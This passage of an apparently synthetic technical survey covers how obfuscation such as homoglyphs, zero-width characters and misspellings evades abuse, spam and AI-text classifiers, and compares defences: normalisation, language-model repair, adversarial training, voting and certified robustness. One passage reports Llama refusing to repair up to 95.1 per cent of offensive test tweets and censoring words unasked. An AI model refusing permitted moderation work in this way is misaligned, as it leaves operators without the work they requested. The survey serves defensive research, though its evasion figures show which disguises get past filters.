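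A dedicated classifier can also fail to read some obfuscated text. *Baszta* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Polish whose remaining failures included words with added spaces, homoglyphs, and digits in place of letters. On a set of 520 prompts, its F1 score fell from 0.496 to 0.415 when digits replaced letters.

Among models from the same company, obfuscation often affects the larger one less. The next table uses results from *SinoGlyphBench* to show the share of originally correct labels that each model kept on 157 obfuscated posts. In these posts, look-alikes from other scripts replaced parts of as many characters as the rules allowed.

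| Company | Lighter model, 2026 test | Kept (%) | Larger model, 2026 test | Kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | 63.3 | V4 Pro | 66.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 91.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0 | GPT-5.5 | 66.7 |

The larger model in each pair kept more of its correct labels, but the company mattered more than size. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept more than any of the other companies' larger models. The models in each pair also differ in age, so size is not the only possible cause of the gap between them.

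Lee and colleagues compared only accuracy, but parameter counts give a rough estimate of the difference in computation. A model performs about two calculations per token for each parameter, or learned number, that it uses. HateBERT has about 110 million parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion for each token, so it performs roughly 445 times as many calculations per token. A general model also has to process the operator's policy. If the policy is 500 tokens long and the comment 20, the input is 26 times as long as the comment alone, although the operator can store and reuse the results of much of the computation on the policy.

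A language model's delay depends heavily on how much it writes, because it produces one token at a time. Writing out a clean copy of the text first helped Qwen3-30B with noisy maths problems, but it would slow moderation. A one-word verdict needs only a token or two, and a clean copy of a 20-token comment would add about 20 more. A few extra seconds may be acceptable for a reported post but would hold up a live chat.

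These differences add up on a large platform. Perspective's peak was 500 million requests a day, or nearly 5,800 a second. At an invented price of $1 per 10,000 messages, checking them all with a large model would cost $50,000 a day. Sending it only the 2 per cent that a small classifier flagged would cut that to $1,000, plus the cost of running the small classifier.

Placing a small classifier before a more capable model saves money, but the small classifier may miss obfuscated abuse that the larger model could detect. The platform can estimate how much abuse it misses this way by sending the large model a random sample of the messages that the small one cleared. At the same invented price, checking one in a thousand of these messages would cost about $49 a day.

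## Cleaning text before it is classified

A platform can try to undo the obfuscation and pass the result to its existing classifier, instead of switching to a model that can handle obfuscated text. This is a form of normalisation, like the lower-casing that turns "You" into "you", but it changes more of the text and so makes more mistakes. In the table, each repair restores the word "idiot" in "You are an idiot", which raises the sentence's score from 0.18 back to 0.92.

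| Repair | Disguised input | Output | Harmless text it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting invisible characters | "idiot" with a zero-width character inside | idiot | A Persian word for "a letter" becomes "names of" |
| Compatibility normalisation (NFKC) | "idiot" in circled letters | idiot | 2⁵ becomes 25 |
| Mapping look-alikes | "idiot" with a Cyrillic о | idiot | Russian "сор" (litter) becomes "cop" |
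| Rejoining split words | idi ot | idiot | "not able" becomes "notable" |
| Correcting spelling | idoit | idiot | The Hebrew name Idit becomes "idiot" |
| Rewriting with a language model | id1ot | idiot | An unfamiliar word becomes a familiar one |
| Reading the text as an image | "idiot" with a Cyrillic о | idiot | Russian "сор" reads as "cop" |

A platform can clean a copy of the message for the classifier and still display the original. Readers then never see any errors the cleaning introduces, but the classifier still labels the text that contains them.

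### Invisible characters

A program can remove most invisible characters by deleting every character that Unicode marks as "default ignorable", but some of these characters change what readers see. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner between two of its letters and "names of" without it. Deleting the same character misspells the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", and deleting the zero-width joiner spoils the appearance of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala.

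Many emoji also need the joiner. A phone stores the female astronaut emoji as a woman, a joiner and a rocket, so without the joiner the reader sees a woman next to a rocket.

A more careful program keeps zero-width characters only where they affect the display. The Unicode Consortium's rules for names and web addresses allow one between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. English letters don't connect in ordinary type, so the program would still delete a zero-width character from the middle of "idiot". For ordinary messages, the program also needs an exception for emoji.

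If a message contains control characters that reverse the order of letters, the program has to put the letters in the order a screen would show them before it deletes the control characters.

### Styled letters and look-alikes

NFKC, Unicode's compatibility normalisation, replaces a character with a plain equivalent if Unicode lists one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) gives the example of ℌ, which becomes H. NFKC also converts circled letters, extra-wide letters and superscripts.

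NFKC can convert ℌ to H because Unicode records that they are the same letter in two styles. Unicode records no such link between the Cyrillic а and the Latin a, which look alike but belong to different alphabets, so NFKC leaves them distinct. Some Cyrillic letters also sound different from the Latin letters they resemble, such as р, which is pronounced like an r. If NFKC converted every look-alike, many Russian words would mix two alphabets, and Russian search engines and spelling checkers would no longer recognise them.

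NFKC can still lose information, especially in mathematics, where a character's style may carry meaning. It also keeps accents, so "idíot" still scores 0.18. A program can separate the accents from the letters and delete them, but this turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus).

A program needs a table of lookalike characters to convert the Cyrillic а to the Latin a. Unicode's confusables data provides one, in which characters that look alike share a prototype. The program separates accents from letters, deletes the default-ignorable characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype, and separates any new accents. Unicode calls the result a skeleton. "Paypal" has the same skeleton whether its a's are Latin or Cyrillic.

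Skeletons are meant for comparing two strings and make poor input for a classifier. The prototype of the digit 1 is a lowercase l, so "id1ot" becomes "idlot" and still scores 0.18. The letter m becomes rn, which turns "muppet" into "rnuppet". A word list could store the skeletons of its entries, but "bum" would then match "burn". In *confusable detection without nfkc*, the developer paultendo describes a team that dropped the rule for m to reduce false positives.

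The order of the repairs also matters, because the two sets of data sometimes convert the same character differently. One example in paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* is the mathematical bold capital I, which NFKC turns into an ordinary I but the confusables data turns into a small l. An insult beginning with that character becomes "idiot" if the program applies NFKC and lower-casing first, and "ldiot" if it maps look-alikes first.

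Mapping every look-alike would damage Russian, as "сор" shows. One compromise is to map only words that mix alphabets, but this misses words spelled entirely in look-alikes, such as "scope", which the Consortium notes can be written wholly in Cyrillic letters. It also warns that searching for words with a double in another alphabet will flag many legitimate ones. It suggests considering the context, since a Cyrillic double of "circle" is reasonable in a Russian web address but suspicious before ".com".

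### Split and joined words

A program can rejoin "idi ot" by checking whether neighbouring fragments form a dictionary word. This is fairly safe unless the fragments are words themselves, in which case joining them can reverse the meaning, as when "You are not able" becomes "You are notable". A cruder program deletes all the spaces and searches for forbidden strings. It would flag "You paid IoT engineers" (IoT is short for "internet of things"), because "paid IoT" becomes "paidiot", which contains "idiot".

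Restoring missing spaces requires a larger search. "Youareanidiot" has 13 letters with 12 gaps between them, and each gap may or may not need a space, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to divide it. A program can score each division by how common its words are. "You are an idiot" scores much higher than the rest because most of them contain fragments that aren't words. But "nowhere" and "now here" are both good English, and the program can only choose correctly between them by using the rest of the sentence.

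Dots inside words cause similar trouble. Deleting them restores "id.iot", but it also turns "U.S." into "us" once the program has lower-cased it.

### Correcting spelling

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) trained a small neural network to correct spelling by predicting which word the writer meant, before a classifier scored the text. The network receives the first letter of each word, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them. "Idiot" and "idoit" therefore produce the same input. So do "salt" and "slat", which the network uses the surrounding words to distinguish.

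The researchers tested it with BERT on sentences from film reviews. An attacking program tried changing the inner letters of words until the classification changed. It could swap two letters, drop one, add one or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| System | Unaltered | One change per sentence | Two changes per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
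| BERT with adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spelling checker, then BERT | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Network, leaving unknown words alone | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Network, with a second network for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Network, replacing unknown words with "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The version with a second network was the most accurate corrector but not the best defence. It got 6.9 words in every 100 wrong, compared with 10.6 for the version that replaced every unrecognised misspelling with "a". An attacker needs only one misspelling that changes the classification, and a corrector that gives many different outputs offers more chances of finding one. Replacing every unrecognised misspelling with "a" removes most of those chances.

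Replacing unknown words with "a" suits film reviews better than moderation. The word "a" is about equally common in good and bad reviews, so it doesn't favour either verdict. In a moderation system, replacing an unknown insult with "a" removes the evidence of abuse. If "muppet" were unknown to the network, "You are a muppet" would become "You are a a".

Correction can also introduce errors into correct text. In a test of whether two sentences meant the same thing, the version that wrote "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89 to 84 per cent, because it changed correctly spelled names of people and organisations. A moderation system that made the same kind of mistake could turn "Thank you, Idit" into "Thank you, idiot", which scores 0.92.

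*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to classify misspelled text without guessing the intended word. The misspelling "aut", for instance, could stand for "at" or "aunt". The researchers sorted the 100,000 most frequent English words into clusters, gave each cluster a code and trained BERT on the codes instead of the words. A misspelling receives the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. If "at" and "aunt" share a code, BERT receives the same input whichever word the writer meant.

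Larger clusters protect against more misspellings but erase more distinctions between words. If "fool" and "foil" shared a code, "You are a fool" and "You are a foil" would get the same score. Jones and colleagues' better version merged clusters only while the gain in consistency outweighed the loss of detail, giving more weight to common words.

The researchers allowed an attacker to make one change to the inner letters of every word. Under this rule, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. Most of these are converted into a few sequences of codes, and for 66 per cent of film review sentences, all the versions produce the same sequence. The researchers could therefore check the effect of every permitted misspelling. For the other systems, they used a program that searched only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than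 the table shows. The figures are average accuracy, in per cent, on six language tasks.

| System | Unaltered text | Misspelled text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained on random misspellings as well | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' corrector, then BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Codes for clusters of words, then BERT | 76.1 | 71.3 (every version checked) |

The codes lower performance by 10.1 percentage points on unaltered text and raise it by 64.7 on misspelled text. If all errors mattered equally, using the codes would improve on BERT alone only when more than about 13 per cent of messages were deliberately misspelled in this way. A platform where nearly all messages are ordinary would get worse results if it applied the codes to every message.

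The guarantee also covers only the permitted changes, which don't include changing one word twice or putting a space inside it. Both papers tested models that are now outdated, and neither tested abuse detection, so their percentages don't apply to present-day moderation systems. Designing any corrector still involves a trade-off between restoring words precisely and limiting the outcomes an attacker can exploit.

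### Repair by language models

A fixed table of look-alike characters needs regular updates. The draft release page for *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) lists 13,047 new characters, bringing the total to 172,848, though many will not resemble Latin letters. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) found previously unseen look-alikes in offensive tweets from every year between 2009 and 2022. They tested whether language models could repair such text without a table.

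The researchers took 1,000 real tweets containing homoglyphs and wrote out the normal form of every altered word by hand, which gave them 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words. They then put these spellings into an existing collection of hateful and ordinary tweets to produce 29,846 altered tweets with known originals.

GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B repaired the tweets in two ways. In the indirect method, a program replaced every non-Latin character with an underscore and the model filled in the blanks. In the direct method, the model received the altered text and identified which characters to replace. The prompts for both methods included a few worked examples.

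The researchers used some of the altered tweets to choose the prompts and the remaining 28,746 to measure how closely the results matched the originals. In a separate test, they ran four hate-speech detectors on 700 real tweets that people had also repaired by hand. The last column shows the detectors' average F1 score.

| Repair | Similarity to original (1 = identical) | Average F1 on real tweets |
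|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| NFKD, a close relative of NFKC | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| cyrtranslit | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| By hand | – | 0.66 |

The four detectors scored between 0.24 and 0.52 on the unrepaired tweets and between 0.56 and 0.69 after GPT-4o-mini's direct repair, almost as high as after repair by hand. The averages are more reliable than the scores for single detectors because some rows in the paper are probably mislabelled. Three of the four sets of results for unrepaired text reappear exactly under different detectors in the results for NFC, a normalisation that leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged. The low average for NFKD comes entirely from one detector.

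Like NFKC, NFKD fails because it doesn't convert Cyrillic letters. Unidecode and cyrtranslit convert them by sound, so if the second p in "apple" is a Cyrillic р, both produce "aprle". The confusables data, which matches letters by appearance, would have restored the p, but Cooper and colleagues did not test it. Their results therefore show that a language model can outperform tables that don't match letters by appearance, but not how much it would add to one that does.

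The detectors' average F1 rose to 0.92 when they trained on repaired tweets from the same collection, compared with 0.83 when they trained on unrepaired ones. Repair therefore helped less once the detectors had learned from disguised examples.

The models also made errors that a table can't make. Both sometimes censored swear words without being asked, replacing letters with asterisks. In one tweet, a single look-alike letter disguised a swear word, and Llama obscured the word further by replacing all but its first letter with asterisks. Llama also refused to repair some tweets, including 95.1 per cent of the test tweets when given one set of examples. High refusal rates usually occurred when the examples contained offensive language, which a moderation system has to process.

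With the indirect method, the model received only a row of blanks for 172 of the disguised spellings, because every letter in them was a homoglyph. The model can work out the word from "id_ot", but "You are an _____" could end in "angel".

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may repair more. A more capable model can still write a fluent sentence with the wrong word, as when the Korean for "seafood" became "beef" in the KOTOX experiment. One safeguard is to have the classifier score both the original and the repaired text and use the higher score. A bad repair then can't hide an insult that was plain in the original, though it can still add one.

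### Reading the text as an image

A program can also draw the message as it would appear on screen, then use text-recognition software or an image-reading model to turn the picture back into words. A Cyrillic о in "idiot" looks like a Latin one, so it comes back as a Latin o. Zero-width characters leave no mark in the picture, and letters stored in the wrong order appear in the right one. The method needs no table of look-alikes, and it keeps joined emoji and Persian words intact because it works from the text as displayed.

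Optical character recognition also confuses characters that look alike to human readers. A small l, a capital I and a 1 may look the same in some fonts, and "modern" may look like "modem". The Cyrillic "сор" and the English "cop" look identical, so the program has to infer the language from the neighbouring words. Even if it reads "id1ot" correctly, the classifier still receives an unknown word. It also can't read a character that is missing from the font used to render the text.

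Drawing text as a picture and reading it back takes far more computing than looking up characters in a table. A platform could reduce the computing by using this method only for messages that contain unexpected alphabets or control characters.

### Treating disguise as a warning sign

A classifier could skip the repair and count the disguise as evidence of abuse, as Le and colleagues suggested for altered spellings. In *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, Huertas-García, Martín and colleagues (2023) trained a model to find disguised words in more than 20 languages. It marks words that contain substituted characters, inserted punctuation or reordered syllables, but doesn't restore them. They used a program to generate the training examples, and the model also recognised some disguises produced by a different program, including upside-down letters. It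 had more difficulty with reordered syllables. It also often missed changes to words such as articles and pronouns, but this matters little for moderation because those words aren't insults.

It is easier to detect unusual text than to tell whether it disguises abuse. Suppose a platform receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are disguised abuse and 30,000 are harmless but unusual. Flagging every unusual message would catch all the disguised abuse, but only 1,000 of the 31,000 flags, or 3.2 per cent, would be correct. The false positive rate would still seem low, at 3 per cent of the 999,000 harmless messages. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each flagged message would need 258 hours to find the 1,000 abusive ones.

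If the platform removes the messages without that review, its errors affect the people who wrote them. Some groups are affected more than others, because ordinary text in some languages contains invisible characters. Suppose that 100,000 of the million messages are harmless ones from people who write in such languages or mix alphabets, and that 20,000 of these count as unusual. The filter would then remove a fifth of this group's messages but only about 1 per cent of everyone else's harmless ones. A filter that counts misspellings would also be more likely to wrongly remove messages from people with dyslexia, second-language writers and people with rare names.

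Disguise is a more useful sign of abuse when combined with other evidence. If a second check confirmed 90 per cent of the disguised abuse and wrongly confirmed 2 per cent of the harmless unusual messages, the platform would flag 900 abusive messages and 600 harmless ones, so 60 per cent of the flags would be right. The second check could compare a message's score before and after cleaning. Cleaning "You are an id1ot" raises its score from 0.18 to 0.92, whereas cleaning a birthday greeting in circled letters leaves the score low. A jump of that size suggests that the writer altered the word that would have triggered the filter. It doesn't prove bad intent, because people who fear a false positive disguise the same words.

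### Synonyms and code words

Cleaning moves text towards a standard form. "You are a fool" is already in standard form, so no repair changes it. A rule that replaced "fool" with "idiot" would make the classifier flag that sentence, but it would also make it flag "Don't let the weather fool you".

Code words are even harder to undo, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do it. A language model given the schoolchildren's code could rewrite "You are a lamp" as "You are an idiot", but it would first have to identify the message as an insult, which is the classifier's task.

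## Training and combining classifiers to resist obfuscation

A platform can change the classifier so that disguises affect its results less, instead of repairing the disguised text. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on obfuscated examples with their correct labels.

### Adversarial training step by step

Developers start with messages that people have already labelled. A program alters some of them, for instance by swapping letters, and each altered message keeps its label because its meaning hasn't changed. The developers add these messages to the training set, retrain the classifier and test it on altered messages that weren't used in training.

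In one training step, the invented classifier gives "You are an idoit" a score of only 0.18 because "idoit" has no weight. The message is labeled "toxic", which counts as 1, so the error is 0.82. Training multiplies the error by a small number called the learning rate and adds the result to the weight of every word in the message. With a learning rate of 0.5, "you", "are", "an" and "idoit" each gain 0.41. Training on harmless messages, labeled 0, then lowers the first three weights again because those words appear there too. "Idoit" doesn't, so its weight keeps rising until the classifier flags the insult.

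A word classifier trained on "idoit" learns only that spelling, so "idito" would still get through. A trigram classifier learns three-character fragments, so training it on "idoit" also raises the score of "iidoit", because the two spellings share four trigrams.

The program must also alter harmless messages. If it alters only insults, every disguised message in the training set is toxic, and the classifier can learn to flag the disguise instead of the insult. Suppose the invented classifier has an extra feature for words that contain a digit, and training gives that feature a weight of 3. Both "You are an id1ot" and "See you t0night" then score 0.82. A test that used only disguised insults would not reveal this mistake.

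If equal shares of harmless and toxic messages contain such digits, the digits don't help the classifier tell them apart. Their weight stays near zero, and the classifier has to learn from the rest of the word. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) disguised harmless comments for this reason in *ContiGuard*, and the Korean dataset KOTOX includes disguised harmless comments for the same reason.

### Text-message filters in service

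Salman and colleagues measured how well existing spam filters handle disguised text messages and how much adversarial training helps. They used 67,010 messages from 2012 to 2024. To test phone apps, they sent messages from a newly registered SIM card, so the apps had no record of the sender and could only use the content. They also tested three online services that check text in general and were not built for text messages.

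| Filter, tested in 2026 | Ordinary spam caught (%) | Harmless messages flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mezo (Android app) | 92.0 | 4.1 |
| SMS Shield (iPhone app) | 72.6 | 7.9 |
| VeroSMS (iPhone app) | 76.4 | 13.0 |
| Spam Hunter (service) | 14.6 | 7.9 |
| OOPSpam (service) | 31.3 | 0.5 |
| Plino (service) | 83.4 | 65.0 |

Plino caught more spam than the other services, but it also flagged most of the harmless messages.

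To check which hidden changes survive delivery, the researchers sent ten messages of each type to an Android phone and ten to an iPhone, both by SMS and by RCS, its internet-based successor. Only the reordering controls failed to arrive intact, so the results for them don't describe a practical threat. The test used one SIM card in one country, and other networks might clean the text in transit.

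In a sample of 300 spam messages, the three apps caught 79 to 90 per cent in their original form. They caught 47 to 55 per cent when common spam words contained an extra space, 43 to 46 per cent with zero-width characters and 40 to 43 per cent with homoglyphs. The evasion rate for homoglyphs was therefore at least 46 to 54 per cent, depending on the app. Salman and colleagues did not report results for the online services on disguised spam. They told the developers about their findings six months before publication and received no reply.

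They also downloaded 33 spam classifiers that other people had published, of which 11 worked. One caught 99.7 per cent of the unaltered sample but only 17.6 per cent with either homoglyphs or zero-width characters. Another caught 78.3 per cent of the unaltered spam and 89.0 per cent when words contained an extra letter. It may have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of spam.

### Does training on one disguise help with another?

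Salman and colleagues next trained seven classifiers of their own, and BERT was the most accurate. They trained one version of BERT on ordinary messages, another on messages that included two kinds of disguised spam, and a third on all nine kinds in the study. The table shows the percentage of disguised spam that each version caught.

| Disguise | Ordinary training | Trained on two disguises | Trained on all nine |
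|---|---|---|---|
| Letter inserted (one of the two) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Zero-width characters (one of the two) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Space inserted | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Letters swapped | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Word replaced by a similar one | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Reordering controls | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that training on one disguise carries over almost completely to others in the same family, such as visible changes to a word, but much less well to different changes in the stored characters. The evidence for near-complete transfer is weak, because BERT with ordinary training already caught 94 to 97 per cent of the visibly altered spam and could improve by only a few points. Homoglyphs left far more room for improvement. The version trained without them did much better on them than BERT with ordinary training,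 but still fell 19.8 points short of the version trained with them. That large gap is specific to homoglyphs, since the gap for reordering controls, which also change the stored characters, was only 4 points.

Training on all nine disguises raised BERT's false positive rate on ordinary messages from 0.30 to 0.82 per cent. At the higher rate, if only 5 per cent of messages were spam, about one in seven flagged messages would be ordinary.

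The researchers disguised only spam, so the study doesn't show how often the classifier would flag a harmless message that contains, for example, a Cyrillic letter. Some of the improvement may come from the classifier learning to treat any disguise as a sign of spam. One passage of the paper gives the training set as the source of the disguised training messages, while another gives the test set. If they came from the test set, the results in the last column are probably too high.

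### Learning new disguises in sequence

New disguises appear after a classifier goes into service. Its operator can retrain it on all the old and new examples, but this takes longer each time. Training on only the newest disguise is faster, but can make the classifier worse at detecting earlier ones. Suppose training on "idoit" has given "oit" a high weight in the trigram classifier. If the next batch contains no "idoit" but many harmless messages about Detroit, training on it will lower that weight.

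Kang and colleagues built ContiGuard to reduce this forgetting. They tested it on English comments from a Jigsaw collection, which a program had disguised in nine ways. Seven changed the words by inserting symbols, repeating, removing or swapping characters, using look-alikes, masking letters or substituting abbreviations. The other two added text, either random harmless words or an introduction by a supposed expert. The researchers kept 4,308 comments for each disguise (38,772 in all) that had fooled existing detectors, so the comments are harder to classify than a random sample of disguised text. Three students checked 50 comments per disguise and gave them an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for how well they kept their original meaning.

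Perspective API classified 64.7 per cent of the comments correctly and OpenAI's moderation service 62.5 per cent, where guessing would get about half right. BERT classifiers trained on a single disguise did well on that disguise but little better than guessing on many others. They transferred much less well than the classifiers in the text-message study. One possible reason is that the harmless comments were disguised too, so a classifier couldn't succeed by flagging anything odd. The comments were also harder to classify, and spam gives other clues, such as links and phone numbers, which the text-message study left unaltered.

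In the main experiment, the classifiers received the nine disguises one after another. The table shows their percentage accuracy at four stages, averaged over four orderings of the disguises. After the last disguise, GEM was the most accurate of eight earlier methods for learning in sequence.

| Training | After 1 disguise | After 3 | After 8 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples together | 84.1 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
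| Newest disguise only | 84.2 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| GEM | 83.9 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| ContiGuard | 87.2 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 86.5 |

ContiGuard stores a few examples of each earlier type of obfuscation, mixes them into later training and penalises changes in how the classifier represents them. It also weakens internal features that push the scores for "toxic" and "harmless" in the same direction, because these don't help to tell the two apart. The classifier takes as input both the comment and notes written by GPT-4o-mini on what the comment may mean and which parts suggest abuse.

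Removing the notes reduced ContiGuard's final accuracy the most, to 82.0 per cent, compared with 84.7 per cent when the stored examples were removed. The version without notes forgot little, since it had started at 83.1 per cent, but it ended 3.9 points below the classifier trained on all the examples together. ContiGuard's small lead over that classifier therefore seems to come from the language model's help rather than from a better way of learning in sequence.

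ContiGuard was more accurate on NoisyHate, a collection of disguised comments written by people, than on its own test set. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because people's disguises are milder. On NoisyHate, a version of ContiGuard that used no notes while classifying processed about 220 comments a second and was still more accurate than GPT-4o-mini alone, which was right 80.1 per cent of the time.

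### Letting several classifiers vote

A platform can also combine the votes of several classifiers that split text differently, but it has to decide how many votes are needed to flag a message. With the invented word and trigram classifiers, requiring one vote catches "You are an idiiot" but also flags "You are a patriot", which only the trigram classifier misclassifies as abuse. If the platform requires two votes, it flags neither message.

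Salman and colleagues compared three voting rules. In one experiment they combined the version of BERT trained on two disguises with an LSTM and fastText, a fast classifier based on word fragments. The table shows the percentage of spam caught.

| Votes needed to flag a message | Ordinary spam | Space inserted | Zero-width characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.7 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 88.6 |
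| Two of three | 99.2 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 48.6 |
| All three | 92.3 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 20.6 |

When one vote was enough to flag a message, the paper's text gives a detection rate of 91.42 per cent for spam with homoglyphs, instead of 88.6. Either figure is better than the 79.7 per cent that the best classifier caught alone. The classifiers tended to miss the same messages, though. Individually, they missed 20.3, 27.6 and 66.6 per cent of this spam, so if their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same message only 3.7 per cent of the time. They actually did so 11.4 per cent of the time. A single BERT with homoglyphs added to its training did better still, at 99.5 per cent, so voting is mainly useful against disguises that the developers didn't foresee.

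When one vote is enough to flag a message, the group also makes every false positive that any of its members makes. This group flagged 2.94 per cent of harmless messages. If 5 per cent of all messages were spam, about 36 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Among the downloaded classifiers, expanding the group from three classifiers to five raised the false positive rate from 0.82 to 13.80 per cent, almost entirely because one of the two added classifiers had a rate of 13.02 per cent.

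The paper reports that the researchers' own seven classifiers together flagged 11.36 per cent of harmless messages, but their separate rates add up to only 6.4 per cent. A group can't flag more harmless messages than its members flag in total, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different test.

Salman and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule according to how much harm a mistake would do. Blocking a one-time password can lock someone out of a bank account, so for such messages they suggest requiring two or three votes, or using a small group of classifiers if one vote is enough. Larger groups that need only one vote suit channels full of advertising. The paper gives no false positive rates for the stricter rules. When all the classifiers must agree, the group's false positive rate can't be higher than the lowest rate among its members, but the table shows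 how much disguised spam the group would miss.

### When the defenders have the code

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which nine teams submitted 23 detectors of machine-written text. The texts came from eleven language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and covered eight kinds of writing, such as news and recipes. The training data included the same models and kinds of writing. Teams that entered the part with disguised text knew the eleven disguises in advance and could use the code that had produced them.

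The next table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that detectors caught when each detector's threshold was set to flag 5 per cent of human texts. The first column of results gives the average for 22 submissions and four older detectors that the organisers included for comparison. The other two columns show the best detector from each of the two winning teams.

| Disguise | Average | Leidos | Pangram |
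|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 49.2 | 97.3 | 91.9 |
| Paraphrase | 60.6 | 92.3 | 91.6 |
| Synonyms | 61.3 | 98.6 | 96.2 |
| Misspellings | 66.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Zero-width characters | 67.9 | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| All eleven disguises | 64.3 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

Homoglyphs, paraphrase and synonyms were the hardest disguises on average, even though the teams had the code for them. The average was low partly because it included weak detectors and some that had not been trained on the competition's data. Two of those caught less than 4 per cent of the texts with homoglyphs. The winners show that a well-trained detector can handle all three disguises when they are known in advance.

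Dugan and colleagues consider homoglyphs difficult mainly for detectors that don't clean the text first. To handle paraphrases and synonym swaps, a detector has to learn to recognize reworded machine text.

The organisers disguised the machine-written texts, so these percentages don't show how many disguised human texts the detectors would flag. One of the older detectors caught 55.7 per cent of the unaltered machine texts but 99.9 per cent of those with zero-width characters, so it was probably reacting to the characters. Some of the texts were also easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to authorship. For example, only the machine-written recipes had numbered steps. When the researchers removed the most obvious of these differences, a RoBERTa detector's score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. They also warn that success with known language models doesn't mean a detector will recognise text from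 new ones.

### From tests to proofs

The results so far come from testing particular altered texts, and an attacker may find a version that the testers didn't try. A ten-word message has 6¹⁰, or 60,466,176, versions if each word has six possible forms. Certified robustness means a proof that none of the changes in a defined set can alter the classifier's decision on a given text.

Synonym encoding, a method by Wang, Jin and colleagues, makes such a proof easy by giving each group of synonyms one shared code. If "idiot", "fool" and "muppet" share a code with a weight of 4, "You are an idiot", "You are a fool" and "You are a muppet" all score 0.92. Swapping words within the group doesn't change the classifier's input, so checking one version is enough to know the result for all of them. But groups can grow too large. "Fool" can mean "trick", and "trick" can mean "stunt", so joining every pair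 of synonyms would give "stunt" the same code as "idiot", and "What a stunt!" would score 0.88.

A classifier can also keep separate weights for synonyms and still have a provable worst case. Suppose a classifier adds up the weights of the words in "Honestly, you are the biggest idiot I have ever met", and each word has six permitted forms, including the original. The lowest possible total comes from using the lowest-weighted form of every word.

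| Word | Lowest weight among its six forms |
|---|---|
| idiot | 2.6 |
| you | 0.2 |
| biggest | −0.3 |
| The other seven words | 0 each |
| Total | 2.5 |

After the classifier subtracts 2, the lowest possible score is 0.62, which is above the threshold, so none of the 60 million versions can get through. The program proved this by looking up only 60 weights. If the forms of "idiot" included "muppet" with a weight of 0, the lowest total would be −0.1 and the lowest score 0.11. The proof would fail, and the insult could in fact get through.

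This calculation is exact because each word contributes separately. In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others. A program can calculate the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could take and pass these ranges to the next layer, but the ranges tend to widen with each layer, so the final range may include a harmless verdict even if no permitted version of the text produces one.

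### Proofs based on random noise

Another method makes many randomly altered copies of a message, classifies each one and uses the majority result. Suppose a program keeps each word of a long abusive message with a probability of 20 per cent, and the classifier flags 75 per cent of the resulting copies. Changing one word of the message affects only the 20 per cent of copies that kept that word. The classifier will still flag at least 55 per cent of all copies, whatever the new word is, so the decision can't change. Changing two words could affect 36 per cent of the copies and lower the flagged share to 39 per cent, so the decision is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

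"You are an idiot" can't get this guarantee, because the hypothetical classifier flags only copies that contain "idiot", and changing that word changes all of those copies. The message shouldn't get the guarantee anyway, since replacing "idiot" with "angel" would make it harmless.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach, called randomised smoothing, to replacing words with synonyms, reordering words, inserting them and deleting them. Earlier methods based on random noise covered only synonyms. Text-CRS uses a different kind of noise for each change. For synonyms, it picks substitutes at random, with close ones more likely than distant ones. It shuffles words for reordering, blanks them out at random for deletion, and adds random numbers to the word vectors for insertion.

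The proof holds within a certified radius, the largest change it covers. For noise drawn from a normal distribution, the basic formula is

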